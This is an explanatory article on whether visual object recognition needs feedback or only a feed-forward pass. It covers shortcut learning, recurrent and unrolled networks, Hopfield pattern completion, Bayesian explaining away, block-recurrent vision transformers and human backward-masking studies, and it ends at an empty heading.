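# Whether vision models depend on feed-forward shortcuts, and what masking and stress tests show

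## What feed-forward, recurrent and shortcut mean, and the three uses of masking

Visual object recognition is the task of naming what an image shows. People do it in a fraction of a second, and artificial neural networks have done it well since the early 2010s. Most of these networks are feed-forward, meaning they compute each layer once, from the image to the answer, and no signal returns to an earlier stage. The brain's visual system has connections in both directions, and many researchers have held that this is why people recognise hidden or degraded objects that models miss. A rival explanation is that a model fails on a hidden object because it learned to rely on a cue, such as the background, that happened to accompany the right answer in its training images. Missing feedback and reliance on such cues are different faults, but people arguing about vision models often confuse them.

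When a mug stands half behind a book, its handle is hidden and its visible part ends at the book's straight vertical edge. In a single feed-forward pass, early layers respond to edges and curves, later layers respond to combinations of them, and the last layer adds up the evidence. The curved rim counts for "mug", while the missing handle and the straight edge count against it. If the training images included enough half-hidden mugs, the learned weights may compensate for this, and the answer may still be right. With feedback, a first rough result, that a book stands in front, can go back to earlier stages, which then assign the straight edge to the book. The missing handle no longer counts against "mug", because the book explains why it isn't visible. Researchers call this explaining away.

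The brain has cells whose responses indicate which of two objects an edge belongs to. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that these cells need information from beyond the small region of the image that drives them directly, and that their signal lags behind the first feed-forward input. Both facts suggest recurrent processing, but they don't prove that recognising the mug depends on it.

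### Connections in networks and in the brain

A recurrent model applies some of its connections repeatedly, so that its state at one step affects the next. Lateral connections link units within one layer or brain area. Feedback connections, also called top-down connections, run from a later layer or area to an earlier one. Spoerer and colleagues built networks with each combination, and in simplified notation the input to layer *m* at time step *t* of their fullest network is a sum:

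z(m, t) = W_b · h(m − 1, t) + W_l · h(m, t − 1) + W_t · h(m + 1, t − 1) + b

Here *h* is the activity of a layer, *b* is a constant, and the three *W* terms are the learned weights of the bottom-up, lateral and top-down connections. Removing the lateral and top-down terms leaves a feed-forward network. Those two terms are zero at the first time step, so even a recurrent network begins with a feed-forward pass. Each later step adds computation, so any advantage of a recurrent network may come entirely from greater computational depth (the number of successive weighted, non-linear steps between input and answer) rather than the direction of its connections.

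Two designs dominate computer vision, and both are feed-forward in their standard form. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, each of which responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs. Later layers filter the output of earlier ones and so respond to larger and more complex patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each patch draw information from all the others, with weights that depend on the patches' content. Information from a patch showing a book's edge can therefore reach a patch showing a mug's rim within one layer. The process is still feed-forward, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and each layer runs once.

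In the brain, the matching route is the ventral visual stream. Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the pattern of activity distinguishes one object from another. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) puts the delay between one area's first response and the next at about 10 milliseconds (ms). By about 100 ms after the image reaches the eye, a first wave of activity that differs from image to image has spread through much of IT. Counting back in 10 ms steps puts V1's first response at about 70 ms if IT is treated as one area, or about 50 ms if it is treated as three.

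Anatomists can tell feed-forward fibres from feedback fibres under the microscope by the layers where they start and end. The cortex is a sheet with six layers of cells (these are not layers in the network sense). Feed-forward fibres start in the upper layers of one area and end in the fourth layer of the next. Feedback fibres start in the lower layers of the later area and end above and below the fourth layer of the earlier one.

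### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Only some of the rules a network could follow fit the training images, and only some of those also work on new test images from the same source. A shortcut does both but fails on out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the training data, while the intended rule works on those too.

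In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. Tests on images from the same source cannot distinguish these rules. A small network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer learned the location rule, and its performance fell to chance once location no longer predicted category. The paper notes in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because its filters respond to a pattern wherever it appears. Both networks are feed-forward, so avoiding this shortcut does not require adding feedback.

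Architecture is only one of four things that influence which rule a network learns, according to Geirhos and colleagues. The others are the training data, the measure of error that training reduces, and the optimisation procedure. In both feed-forward and recurrent networks, the most common error measure for classification encourages the network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor.

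Animals can also learn shortcuts, even though their brains are full of feedback connections. Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were using the smell of the paint, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for odour. The story rests on a personal communication about work from decades ago, so it is more an illustration than a result, but comparative psychologists call this well-known pattern unintended cue learning.

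A feed-forward network can also recognize objects without using the background as a shortcut. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) rendered objects from seven categories at random sizes, positions and angles and pasted them onto randomly chosen backgrounds. They used each background only once, so it carried no information about the object. On 1,960 such images, a simple readout recovered the category as well from the best feed-forward networks of the day as from recordings of IT cortex in two macaques. This shows that feed-forward features are enough for recognition without help from the background. Because the readout was newly fitted to these images, the experiment does not show whether the same networks, with their original readouts, rely on the background when it is informative.

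The two properties give four combinations, each with a real case:

| | Relies on the shortcut in question | Does without it |
|---|---|---|
| No recurrent connections | The fully connected network that sorts stars from moons by location (Geirhos and colleagues) | Convolutional networks whose features separate objects on unrelated backgrounds (Cadieu and colleagues) |
| Recurrent connections | Rats that tell painted walls apart by smell (Geirhos and colleagues) | People, who typically sort the stars from the moons by shape (Geirhos and colleagues) |

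Each cell concerns one shortcut only. A network that ignores the background may still depend on surface texture.

Suppose a model recognizes a mug in full view but fails when a grey square covers the handle. The model may lack any process that accounts for hidden parts. It may have learned to recognize mugs only by their handles, which would be a shortcut. Or its training images may never have included grey squares. The failure alone does not distinguish between these explanations, so it does not show that a lack of feedback caused it.

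### Three procedures called masking

In backward masking, psychologists briefly show a person an image and follow it with a second pattern, the mask, to cut short the processing of the image. The time from the start of the image to the start of the mask is the stimulus onset asynchrony, or SOA. Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007) explain the reasoning behind the method in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*. Recordings from animals show that a mask leaves the early part of a cell's response essentially intact but interrupts the later part, which includes signals from higher areas. If a mask impairs recognition of half-hidden mugs but not of whole ones, late processing probably matters for recognizing the half-hidden ones.

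That inference has two weak points. First, researchers disagree about when feedback begins to matter. Serre and colleagues estimate that signals from higher areas begin to matter at an interval of roughly 40 to 60 ms between image and mask, while *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) treats even a 200 ms masked display as mostly feed-forward. The choice of cutoff changes how the same data are interpreted. Second, a mask may impair performance without disrupting feedback. *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking* (2014) discusses object-substitution masking, which many had attributed to disrupted feedback, and reports Francis and Hermens's counter-argument that purely feed-forward models reproduce the main findings.

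In input masking, an experimenter covers, deletes or replaces part of a model's input and records how the answer changes. Timing plays no role. The procedure can show which parts of an image an answer depends on. For example, if the model still answers "cow" when a patch covers the cow, but not when a patch covers the grass, its answer depended on the grass. But input masking is a poor stand-in for natural occlusion. Spoerer and colleagues point out that in people, deleting parts of an object lowers accuracy more than hiding them behind something does, and the early brain responses also differ. A visible book covering a handle explains why the handle is missing in a way that a gap doesn't.

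The third procedure removes the image, keeps the question and measures how many answers are still correct. It suits vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Systems that could succeed without the visual input predate today's models. Geirhos and colleagues cite some that answered questions about a film without access to it, and others that produced plausible captions for images they had not received. A score well above chance shows that the text alone contains usable cues and that the benchmark is a poor measure of vision. It does not show that the model ignores the image when it has one, and it has no bearing on whether the model uses feedback.

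### The case for one fast pass, and the wiring that speaks against it

The idea that recognition needs only a single feed-forward sweep began with measurements of its speed. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 ms and asked people to respond only if they saw an animal. Electrical signals over the front of the head differed between trials with and without animals from about 150 ms after the flash, so the visual processing had to be complete by then. Inferotemporal cortex (IT) becomes active only at around 100 ms, which leaves little time for signals to go back down the visual pathway and up again.

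In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they sorted entirely new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. Practice does not seem to reduce the number of processing stages. VanRullen (2008) added evidence from masking in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*. When the mask appears about 30 ms after the image appears, the earliest correct responses are almost unaffected, as if the mask followed the image through the same stages without catching up.

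Speed shows that there is time for only a single pass, but not whether a single pass is enough. Serre and colleagues addressed that question by building a single-pass model, which alternates between simple and complex units. Simple units respond most strongly when their input matches a stored pattern, and the response falls off along a bell-shaped curve as the match worsens. Complex units pass on the strongest response from a group of simple units tuned to the same pattern at slightly different positions and sizes, which makes the result tolerant of small changes in position and size. The full model has about ten million units, arranged in stages that progress from oriented edges to whole views of objects.

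The test used 600 pictures with animals and 600 without, chosen so that crude image statistics would not reveal which were which. Twenty-four people saw each picture for 20 ms, then a blank screen for 30 ms, then a mask. They were right about 80% of the time and the model 82%, although the researchers had not tuned any part of the model to the human data. People and the model also tended to make errors on the same images, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.84 depending on how far away the animal was.

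This is the best early evidence for the single pass, but the same paper also reports its limits. People beat the model when the mask came later than 80 ms or not at all. The model's accuracy also dropped markedly as clutter increased, which the authors took as a sign that feedback has a key role in cluttered images. Similar scores are also weaker evidence than they look because, as Geirhos and colleagues warn, a model can perform like a human without using a human-like strategy.

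Based on these findings, DiCarlo and colleagues make a claim about core recognition, which they define as telling an object apart from all others within 200 ms of viewing, despite changes in position, size, angle and background, and without advance cues about what will appear or where. A weighted sum of the spikes of a few hundred IT neurons, counted over about 50 ms, is enough for the task. The simplest hypothesis, they argue, is that core recognition needs no feedback between areas. This still allows for recurrence within a single area, where loops can complete in under 10 ms and probably shape even the first IT response. They expect feedback between areas to contribute when scenes are cluttered or ambiguous.

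The main reason to doubt that a single feed-forward pass fully explains vision is anatomical. Spoerer and colleagues note that feedback connections in the ventral stream are about as dense as feed-forward ones, and a theory of vision that gives them no role is incomplete. Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), whom Serre and colleagues cite in support of their own reading, are among those who propose that a first sweep builds a basic description and recurrent signals then make harder tasks possible. Activity in IT fits this proposal because it keeps changing while the image stays still, which *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (2018) presents as evidence against the single-pass account.

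But the existence of feedback connections doesn't show what they are for. They could serve attention, or slow learning that sets up a pathway which then runs in one direction, as DiCarlo and colleagues themselves point out. They add that settling the dispute requires naming the recognition tasks that supposedly need feedback. In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) name one such task, recognizing an object partly hidden by something in front of it.

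## Theory: what repeated processing adds to a single pass

Explaining why feedback would help with a partly hidden object requires identifying something that a single pass through the layers can't do. This is difficult because any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps gives exactly the same answers as some deeper feed-forward network.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

The simplest recurrent network has one layer, with lateral connections from the layer to itself. Its activity at step *t* is

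h(t) = f(Wx + U · h(t − 1))

Here *x* is the image, *W* holds the weights that bring the image into the layer, *U* holds the weights of the lateral connections, and *f* is a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer starts silent, so h(0) = 0, and the first three steps are

h(1) = f(Wx)

h(2) = f(Wx + U · f(Wx))

h(3) = f(Wx + U · f(Wx + U · f(Wx)))

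The last line describes a three-layer feed-forward network, in which no signal returns to an earlier layer. The innermost layer computes f(Wx). The next one passes that result through *U*, adds Wx and applies *f*, and the outermost layer does the same. The network is unusual only in that the image enters at every layer and all the layers share weights.

Feedback connections unroll in the same way. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) show this for a network of three areas by making a copy of each area for every time step. A feedback connection from the third area to the second then runs from the third area's copy at one time step to the second area's copy at the next, so it points forwards like all the other connections.

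A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into an equivalent feed-forward network, but van Bergen and Kriegeskorte don't conclude that recurrence is redundant. They regard feed-forward networks as a special case of recurrent ones, with the recurrent weights set to zero. An unrolled network may also be too large to fit in a skull or a phone. A network that processes a continuous stream of images and carries its state forward indefinitely would unroll into an infinitely deep network.

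For a single still image, though, the equivalence holds, which limits what researchers can infer from behaviour. If people recognise a half-hidden mug and a particular feed-forward model doesn't, a deeper one could still match them. To show that recurrence matters, researchers have to look at timing or wiring, or compare networks with equal resources.

A recurrent network saves weights by applying the same layer repeatedly. A convolution with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. (A channel is the map of one filter's responses across the image.) A recurrent network that applies this convolution eight times still stores 36,864 weights, while eight separate layers store 294,912. Both perform 294,912 multiplications for each position in the image, so recurrence saves storage but not computation. In a brain, eight steps would take 80 ms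 at about 10 ms per step, which is DiCarlo and colleagues' estimate of the delay from one visual area to the next.

Some successful feed-forward designs are already close to recurrent ones. In a residual network, or ResNet, each layer computes a change and adds it to its input:

h(l + 1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l))

If every layer uses the same function *F*, then *l* can also count time steps, and the ResNet is a recurrent neural network (RNN). Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, built such a network and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It had orders of magnitude fewer weights than the corresponding ResNet but performed about as well. They first described the equivalence as holding for "a shallow RNN", then narrowed this in a later version to "a special type of shallow RNN".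 Some restriction is necessary because, in the formula, the network has to carry its old state forward unchanged and add to it.

### What is left for recurrence to offer

Having fewer weights saves space and could also help a network learn, since it has fewer numbers to estimate from limited experience. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte offer the learning benefit only as a possibility, because very large feed-forward networks generalise surprisingly well. They also note that a network can save weights this way only when the same operation is useful repeatedly.

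Tracing a contour is a task of that kind. A contour is a chain of short edges, each roughly in line with the next. Storing a template for every possible contour would take an enormous number of units, but a single local rule for which pairs of edges belong together can extend a contour step by step. The clearest links are made first and then provide context for the doubtful ones. Linsley and colleagues built a network that learns such rules in its lateral connections. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte report that it used far fewer weights than the best feed-forward models and was competitive with them at contour tracing.

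A recurrent network can also vary its number of steps. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a later network by Spoerer and colleagues that computes its uncertainty after each step as the entropy of its class probabilities, −Σ p log p. This is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when many classes share it. The network stops once the entropy falls below a threshold, so it takes fewer steps on easy images than on hard ones. The researchers compared it with three feed-forward networks of different sizes. When they set the threshold so that the recurrent network did the same average amount of arithmetic as one of these networks, it was about as accurate. One recurrent network could therefore replace all three, with the threshold adjusted to trade speed for accuracy.

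The third advantage is that later stages can send information back to earlier ones. Someone who rings the doorbell at their mother's house expects to see her face. Areas outside the visual cortex hold that expectation, so it can influence vision only through feedback connections. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte concede that this may be a shallow form of recurrence. If the expectation only strengthens the response to some features and weakens the response to others, one downward sweep and one upward sweep are enough, and a feed-forward network could model the upward sweep perfectly.

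They argue that the brain also runs a cycle in which a rough guess about the object refines the description of its parts, and the refined description improves the guess, until the process settles. This cycle differs from the competition between responses that many feed-forward models already contain. The complex units in Serre and colleagues' single-pass model, for example, pass on only the strongest of several responses. Real neurons would need lateral connections to compute that maximum, as van Bergen and Kriegeskorte observe of such operations in general, but the model computes it only once.

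### Pattern completion

One proposal is that repeated processing helps a network recognize partly hidden objects by letting it fill in the missing parts from memory. An attractor network has certain stable states, called attractors, and returns to them from nearby states. If the attractors are the patterns for familiar objects, an incomplete pattern will tend to develop into a complete one.

The textbook case is the Hopfield network. Each unit *i* has a state s_i of +1 (feature present) or −1 (feature absent), or 0 at the start if there is no evidence. To store a set of patterns, the designer sets the weight between units *i* and *j* to the sum of p_i × p_j over all the patterns *p*. Features that occur together get positive weights, and features that exclude each other get negative ones. The units then update one at a time. Each unit multiplies the other units' states by the connecting weights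 and adds up the results. It switches to +1 if the total is positive, switches to −1 if it is negative, and keeps its current state if it is zero.

This process always settles into a stable state. The energy, E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j, falls whenever a unit changes its state to match the sign of a non-zero total input. The network has finitely many states, so the energy cannot fall forever.

A network of eight units is enough to store one pattern for a mug and one for a bowl:

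| | Units 1–2 | Units 3–4 | Units 5–6 | Units 7–8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored mug | + + | + + | − − | − − | Stable |
| Stored bowl | + + | − − | + + | − − | Stable |
| Mug, units 4 and 8 unknown | + + | + 0 | − − | − 0 | Mug |
| Mug, units 3 to 6 unknown | + + | 0 0 | 0 0 | − − | Undecided |
| Mug, units 3 and 4 wrong | + + | − − | − − | − − | Mug or bowl, depending on the order of updates |

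In the third row, unit 4 has a weight of +2 from unit 3, −2 from units 5 and 6, and 0 from the rest. Its total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so it switches to +1, which is the right value for a mug. Unit 8's total is −6, so it switches to −1, which completes the mug.

The last two rows show where completion fails. If the visible features are the ones that mugs and bowls share, the network cannot tell which object is present, however long it runs. If something in front of the mug produces false features instead of a gap, the network treats them as evidence about the mug. The state in the last row matches both stored patterns equally well, so the outcome depends on chance differences in timing. A book in front of a mug produces false features because it replaces the handle with a straight edge. A system that could recognise the edge as the book's would avoid the problem.

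### Explaining away

The second proposal is about that step: using the object in front to account for what is missing. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose mugs and bowls are equally likely, and an observer sees no handle. For a mug this happens with probability 0.1, because the handle is sometimes round the back. For a bowl it happens with probability 0.95, since a few bowls do have handles. Then

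P(mug | no handle seen) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.525 ≈ 0.10

Suppose a book covers the place where a handle would be. The observer would see no handle whether the object was a mug or a bowl, so both probabilities become 1, and P(mug) returns to 0.5. Not seeing a handle is no longer evidence about which object it is.

The answer then depends on other evidence. Suppose the visible part has tall, straight sides, which are three times as likely for a mug as for a bowl, and that this evidence is independent of the handle for a given type of object. Accounting for the book gives P(mug) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, whereas an observer who ignores the book gets (3 × 0.1) / (3 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.24 and answers "bowl".

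The observer may also be unsure whether the book covers the place where the handle would be. If there is an even chance that it does, the probability of seeing no handle is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 for a mug and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975 for a bowl. Ignoring the sides again, P(mug) is 0.55 / 1.525, or about 0.36. As the observer becomes surer that the book covers that place, P(mug) moves towards 0.5. Repeated processing can help here because a better estimate of the object in front improves the estimate of the object behind it, and the reverse can also be true.

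The same calculation also shows why explaining away doesn't strictly require feedback. The evidence about the book and the evidence about the handle only have to be combined before the network produces its answer. A feed-forward network can detect the book in one layer and weigh the missing handle in a later one, and a vision transformer can combine the evidence through attention. Feedback would achieve the same result with less hardware. Experiments, such as those of Kang and colleagues, are needed to determine whether trained networks learn either method.

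### Feed-forward transformers that behave as if they repeat themselves

If deep feed-forward networks can imitate recurrent ones, some may already learn to do so in training. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, looked for this in vision transformers. They compared the internal state after each layer with the states after all the others, and found that the networks divide into a few groups of consecutive layers with similar states. Similar states can come from different computations, so they also tested whether one layer, applied repeatedly, could replace a whole group.

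The block-recurrent hypothesis is that a trained transformer's many layers can be replaced by a much smaller number of blocks, each applied several times in a row, at the same computational cost. A block here is one transformer layer with its full set of weights. The replacement has to reproduce the state after every layer to within a small error, because a network that matched only the final answer might compute it differently.

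Their main test used DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, in a version with 12 layers. An algorithm divided the layers into groups by similarity. With two groups, one block runs seven times to imitate layers 1 to 7, and a second runs five times to imitate layers 8 to 12:

state after layer 12 ≈ B₂⁵(B₁⁷(patches))

The researchers named the resulting network Raptor. At first they trained each block to predict DINOv2's next state both from DINOv2's true current state and from the block's own previous output. They soon phased out the true states, so that each block had to work from its own output alone. In a test with three blocks, training on the true states alone gave an accuracy of 3.9%, because small errors built up from step to step. The full procedure reached 83.0%.

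Jacobs and colleagues scored the networks with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's output while the network itself stays fixed. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs, the two-block Raptor scored 81.2%, which is 96% of DINOv2's 84.5%. Raptor fell further behind at labelling every pixel of a scene, with an overlap score of 39.6 against DINOv2's 47.5. A smaller DINOv2 model scored lower than Raptor on ImageNet, at 80.9%, but higher on the pixel task, at 44.6. So Raptor loses more on a task that depends on fine detail at each location, and deciding which object owns an edge probably depends on such detail.

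Some of the transformer's repetition must come from its architecture rather than its training, because in smaller experiments Raptor networks could imitate untrained transformers even better than trained ones. Every layer in a transformer adds a change to a running state, as in a ResNet. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that both architecture and training contribute. Raptor's blocks receive a signal that indicates which layer they are imitating, so they don't perform exactly the same operation each time. Adding this signal raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in the three-block test.

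### Transformers with a single block

Two groups have since trained transformers that use one block throughout. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained theirs from scratch, without imitating an existing network. Their medium-sized model stores 8.6 million weights instead of 86.6 million but does the same amount of computation. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, also trained plain single-block models, then a version in which part of the block changes with depth. This version stores four sets of weights for the part that processes each patch on its own, and mixes them in proportions that depend on how far the computation has progressed.

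| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byra and colleagues: separate layers | 78.2 | 78.9 | 80.8 |
| Byra and colleagues: one block repeated | 68.1 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| Bulat and colleagues: separate layers | 79.9 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Bulat and colleagues: one block repeated | 70.6 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Bulat and colleagues: one block, weights mixed by depth | 78.2 | 83.0 | 83.8 |

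At medium size, plain repetition lowers accuracy by 1 point in Byra and colleagues' experiments and by 6.4 points in Bulat and colleagues'. The repeated blocks score about the same, 77.9% and 76.4%, so most of the difference comes from the networks with separate layers, which Bulat and colleagues trained to a much higher accuracy. Their training recipe seems to have helped separate layers but not a repeated block, and the small loss that Byra and colleagues report may be partly due to a weak baseline. The gap at medium size disappears once the weights can vary with depth, which suggests that the layers of a good transformer do related but not identical work.

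A repeated block can still do different things at different steps, because the state it receives keeps changing. Byra and colleagues followed individual attention mechanisms through the 12 steps of their medium model. The best one picked out the object most accurately around the middle of the run, while classification accuracy rose sharply after about six steps and kept rising. Stopping this model early would give poor answers, so repetition alone doesn't let a model trade accuracy for speed flexibly, as Spoerer and colleagues' network can.

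Bulat and colleagues got closer to that flexibility by skipping random steps during training. One trained network then worked at 8, 12, 16 or 24 steps, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 82.6% at 8 steps to 83.7% with more. But the user chooses the number of steps before the network processes the image, and the mixture of weights is the same for every image, so a half-hidden mug gets no more processing than one in full view.

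### Why reuse is not feedback

DINOv2 is still a feed-forward network that computes each of its 12 layers once. Raptor is a separate, recurrent network that approximates it with some loss. Raptor has no feedback in the anatomical sense, because its first block runs seven times and passes its result to the second, which sends nothing back. A network with only one block has no later layer to send feedback, so its recurrent connections are lateral.

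Pattern completion in these networks is more plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Jacobs and colleagues found that the direction of DINOv2's internal state settles in the late layers, in regions that differ from class to class. When they added a little noise to the state partway through, the later layers partly corrected it. They describe the regions as attractors. But correcting a small random disturbance inside the network is very different from recognizing an object half covered by a book. DINOv2 also stops after its last layer, so the experiment can't show whether the state would stay there if processing continued.

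Running a single-block network for extra steps shows whether it settles into a stable state. *Training Crossroads for Recurrent Vision Transformers* (Gruszczynski, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the team of Byra and colleagues, reports this test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A network trained for 12 steps reached an accuracy of 65.8%, but when the same network ran for 60 steps, accuracy fell to 2.9%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. Unlike a Hopfield network, which stays at a stored pattern once it reaches it, this one drifted away from its answer. Training the network to give the right answer at several points along a longer run made it far more stable but somewhat less accurate. One version trained over 96 steps scored 63.5%, and still scored 61.3% after 192. Reusing the weights therefore doesn't produce stable states by itself, and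 a designer has to train for them.

The transformer results undermine the assumption that a feed-forward network cannot refine an answer gradually. Twelve layers can do much of what a few repeated blocks do, so when a model without recurrent connections fails on a hidden object, we can't conclude from its design alone that it failed for lack of gradual refinement.

None of the four transformer papers reports accuracy on occluded or corrupted images. Byra and colleagues blank out random rectangles in their training images but test on ordinary photographs. Gruszczynski and colleagues use "robustness" to mean robustness to extra steps. Raptor's 96% also comes from ordinary photographs, and the share could be higher or lower when part of an object is hidden.

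## Experiments that cut short people's processing of an image

Accuracy alone can't show whether people use recurrent processing to recognise hidden objects, so researchers also study timing. In healthy volunteers, they usually do this with backward masking.

### A masked trial

Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012), in *The Limits of Feedforward Vision*, used a typical procedure. A volunteer looks at a small cross for 300 ms, then sees a picture of an object for 100 ms. On masked trials, but not unmasked ones, a jumble of patches cut from the experiment's pictures immediately replaces it for another 100 ms. The volunteer then sees six category names and presses a key to choose one. The time from the start of the picture to the start of the mask, called the SOA, is 100 ms here. Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, give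 25 to 150 ms as the typical range.

Whether a mask interrupts feedback depends on how long signals take to travel. If each step between areas takes about 10 ms in either direction, a signal needs 30 ms to go from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT, and another 30 ms to return. V1 receives nothing from IT until about 60 ms after it first responds. If the mask starts 25 ms after the image, V1 is already responding to the mask when this feedback arrives, so signals about the image come down while signals about the mask go up. Wyatte and colleagues credit Lamme and Roelfsema with the idea that this mismatch impairs perception. The first feed-forward sweep avoids the mismatch because it reaches every area 25 ms before the mask's signals do.

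A mask limits the time for all processing of the image, both feed-forward and recurrent. A loop between neighbouring areas takes only 20 ms, and a loop within one area can take less than 10 ms, so even a mask at 25 ms comes too late to block the first round of either. A mask at 100 ms leaves time for a full trip to IT and back. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, a 2014 review, reports that recurrent processing can first become involved as early as 100 ms after the image appears.

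The picture usually stays on the screen until the mask replaces it, so a shorter SOA also means a shorter look at the picture. Unmasked trials are therefore essential for isolating the mask's own effect. Researchers subtract accuracy on masked trials from accuracy on unmasked trials that show the picture for the same amount of time, and call the difference the masking cost.

### Hidden and faint objects

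Wyatte and colleagues analysed the answers of 16 students, who sorted grey pictures of cannons, cars, fish, guns, keys and trumpets. All the objects were longer than they were tall, so nobody could identify a category by its general orientation. The researchers hid parts of each object by stamping soft-edged grey blobs onto it at random places, 29 times for light occlusion and 73 times for heavy occlusion. In another condition, they kept the occlusion light but cut the contrast to a quarter.

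The mask lowered accuracy even for the clearest pictures, but it lowered accuracy more for the heavily occluded ones (p = 0.03) and the faint ones (p < 0.001). The researchers concluded that recurrent processing helps the brain identify degraded objects and that the mask interferes with this processing.

The researchers then ran the experiment on a model with layers for V1, V2 and V4 together, IT, and the six categories. Feedback supplies 10 to 20% of a layer's input. When half of an object is hidden, the early layers respond weakly. Feedback from the pattern forming in the IT layer strengthens their responses, which then improve the pattern in IT. A mask after 20 processing cycles arrives just as this exchange is starting. When only a fifth of the object is hidden, the exchange has already finished by then. With the feedback connections switched off, activity levels off soon after the first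 responses, and how closely it matches the activity for the complete object depends only on how much of the object is visible.

The model reproduced the pattern of human results well, but the researchers chose the mask's timing in the model (25 cycles) to give the best fit. The fit therefore shows that feedback could produce these results at some timing, but not whether it does so at the brain's actual speed.

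The soft grey blobs also limit what the experiment tests. O'Reilly, Wyatte and colleagues (2013) explain in *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* that blurred blobs add few new edges, which suits a model that cannot assign an edge to the object in front. The task therefore tests the completion of a weak pattern, not explaining away.

### Recognising an object from a tenth of its surface

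In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017), Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues combined masking in volunteers with recordings from inside the brain and network models. They made 40 versions of each of 325 pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles, showing the object only through randomly placed round windows. In the main experiment, 21 people saw pictures for 25 to 150 ms, followed by either a grey screen or a noise pattern for 500 ms, and chose one of the five categories.

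Without a mask, people recognised whole objects almost perfectly. They were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible, compared with 20% for guessing. Longer viewing helped a little.

People recognised whole objects about as well with a mask as without one, except at the shortest SOAs. With a mask, their accuracy on partly visible objects fell sharply across a wide range of visibility levels and at SOAs up to 100 ms.

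Two further experiments address doubts about this result. People may have learned from experience what half-hidden chairs and faces look like, so Tang and colleagues repeated the test with unfamiliar shapes. People could still categorise the shapes from fragments, and the mask again impaired their performance. In the other experiment, the objects stood behind a black surface with holes in it instead of having parts missing, and the mask still impaired recognition.

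Objects were also easier to recognise from fragments with the black surface than from the same kind of fragments without it, as explaining away would predict. But Tang and colleagues concentrated on fragments without a surface because they are harder to recognise.

### Slower brain responses to the images that masks hurt most

If masks interrupt extra processing, they should impair recognition most for the images that need the most of it. Tang and colleagues tested this with earlier recordings from electrodes that doctors had placed in the brains of patients with epilepsy. The patients had seen fragments of 25 objects for 150 ms without a mask. The researchers defined each picture's delay as the time of the peak electrical response. Different fragments of the same object could produce different delays. For one object, the peak came at 206 ms for one set of fragments and at 248 ms for another.

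They then showed 650 of these exact pictures, with masks, to 33 other people and plotted accuracy against SOA for each picture. The masking index summarises the plot:

masking index = 1 − (normalised area under the curve of accuracy against SOA)

A picture that people always recognise, however soon the mask follows, has an area of 1 and an index of 0. If the mask leaves people guessing among five categories at every SOA, the area is 0.2 and the index is 0.8. The index was 0.03 for the fragments with the peak at 206 ms and 0.20 for those with the peak at 248 ms.

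Pictures with a higher index tended to produce later responses, with a correlation of 0.37 (p = 0.004) after the researchers allowed for image difficulty and for differences between the two electrodes they used. The delay therefore accounts for roughly a seventh of the variation in the index. Tang and colleagues call the relationship weak and point to several sources of noise, including that they measured each delay on a single trial and that the patients were not the people who did the masking test. The correlation held only for pictures from the category to which each electrode responded most strongly, and not for the other categories (p = 0.33).

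### Networks trained on whole objects

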